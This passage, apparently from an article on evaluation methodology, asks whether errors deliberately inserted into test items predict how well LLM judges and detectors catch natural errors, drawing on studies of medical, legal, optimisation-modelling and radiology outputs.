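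OpenAI's o3 also led clearly on both Adversarial MedQA, which has natural flaws, and GPQA Diamond Plus, which has inserted ones. The order of the lower-ranked models changed between datasets. The smaller o3-mini identified inserted flaws in the science solutions well but did very poorly on natural flaws in the legal arguments, where the Claude models did well. A weakness in law would explain o3-mini's results just as well as a weakness on natural flaws.

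CELS also gives some idea of how many natural errors a careful review leaves out. Two doctors checked 2,383 sentences about surgery. Both objected to 598 of them, and only one objected to another 479. The researchers excluded these 479 from the test as ambiguous. If each doctor had flagged half of them, each would have flagged about 837 sentences in all. A relative of the fault-seeding formula treats one reviewer's finds as the seeded errors for the other:

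total = first reviewer's finds × second reviewer's finds / finds in common

This gives 837.5 × 837.5 / 598, or about 1,173 flawed sentences, including 96 that both doctors missed. By this estimate, the test contains only about half of the flawed sentences. The calculation assumes that every objection was right and that the doctors noticed flaws independently. Mistaken objections would make the estimate too high, while flaws that are hard for anyone to see would make it too low.

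### Whether the best evaluator stays the best

Even if inserted errors give the wrong detection rate, they could still help people choose between evaluators. In the most direct test of this, *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran the same two detectors on inserted and natural errors.

The two detectors, which both used DeepSeek-V3.2, checked whether a language model had correctly turned a business problem into equations and code. A typical error changes "exactly two" to "at most two". One detector examined everything in a single pass, while the other, OptArgus, divided the work among several specialised agents.

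| Test | Measure | Single pass | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 484 correct items | Share with no false alarm | 48% | 85% |
| 1,266 items with one inserted error | Share in which the first diagnosis named the right broad category | 72% | 77% |
| 6,292 outputs from 13 language models | F1 for detecting whether an output had an error | 0.52 | 0.62 |

OptArgus beat the other detector on both inserted and natural errors, and did so again when the researchers replaced DeepSeek with a Qwen model. But with only two detectors, the rankings on inserted and natural errors would match half the time by chance. A comparison of five evaluators would be much more informative, because their rankings would match by chance only once in 120 times. The table also uses different measures for the two kinds of error, so it can't show whether the natural errors were harder to detect.

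Experts labelled all 6,292 outputs, which reduces selection bias because an error didn't have to attract a complaint to be included. They found mistakes in defining the variables in 1,126 outputs, but mistakes in the objective, the quantity to maximise or minimise, in only 92. A checklist that gives each kind of error equal weight would exaggerate the importance of mistakes in the objective. An experimenter can correct for this by weighting each detection rate by how often that kind of error occurs naturally, though inserted errors may still be easier or harder to detect than natural ones of the same kind.

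Earlier evidence on rankings is mixed. When Eigler and colleagues used damaged texts to rank automatic metrics, the ranking closely matched human judgements in some set-ups but not in others. In *GO FIGURE*, poor performance on inserted errors predicted performance on model-written summaries more reliably than good performance did. Inserted errors may therefore be safer for ruling out weak evaluators than for picking the best one.

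Judges can also show different weaknesses on inserted and natural errors. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), judges found most of the false findings that GPT-4.1 had inserted into radiology reports, but undercounted missing findings when a report had more than one. On reports with natural errors annotated by experts, most judges counted too many errors when there were fewer than six and too few when there were more. The two sets of reports came from different collections, so the difference may not be due to how the errors arose.

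### Matched copies for natural errors

Supporters of inserted errors can reply that natural errors make poor test material. An experimenter who inserts an error knows exactly where it is and has a copy of the answer without it. Li and colleagues used inserted errors because they needed an exact label for each one, but they acknowledged that such errors don't reproduce the variety of real mistakes.

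With natural errors, a flag outside the annotated passages is hard to interpret. Of the passages Gemini 3.1 Pro marked in *JuICE* that matched no confirmed error, some were presumably false alarms, but others may have been real errors that the annotators overlooked. Natural errors also come without a correct copy of the answer, so the experimenter can't calculate paired discrimination.

This is a good reason to use inserted errors when comparing prompts or amounts of evidence, because the error has to stay the same across the comparison. It doesn't mean that the detection rate for inserted errors reliably predicts the rate for natural ones.

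An experimenter can also create a matched copy by correcting a natural error and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. Nikkei's corrections supply both the wrong and the right wording. A judge could grade the article once with "sales" and once with "operating profit", and paired discrimination would show whether it reacts to the mistake. Any undiscovered errors elsewhere in the article would appear in both copies, so flags on them would tend to cancel out. Selection bias would remain, because only errors that someone has noticed can be corrected.
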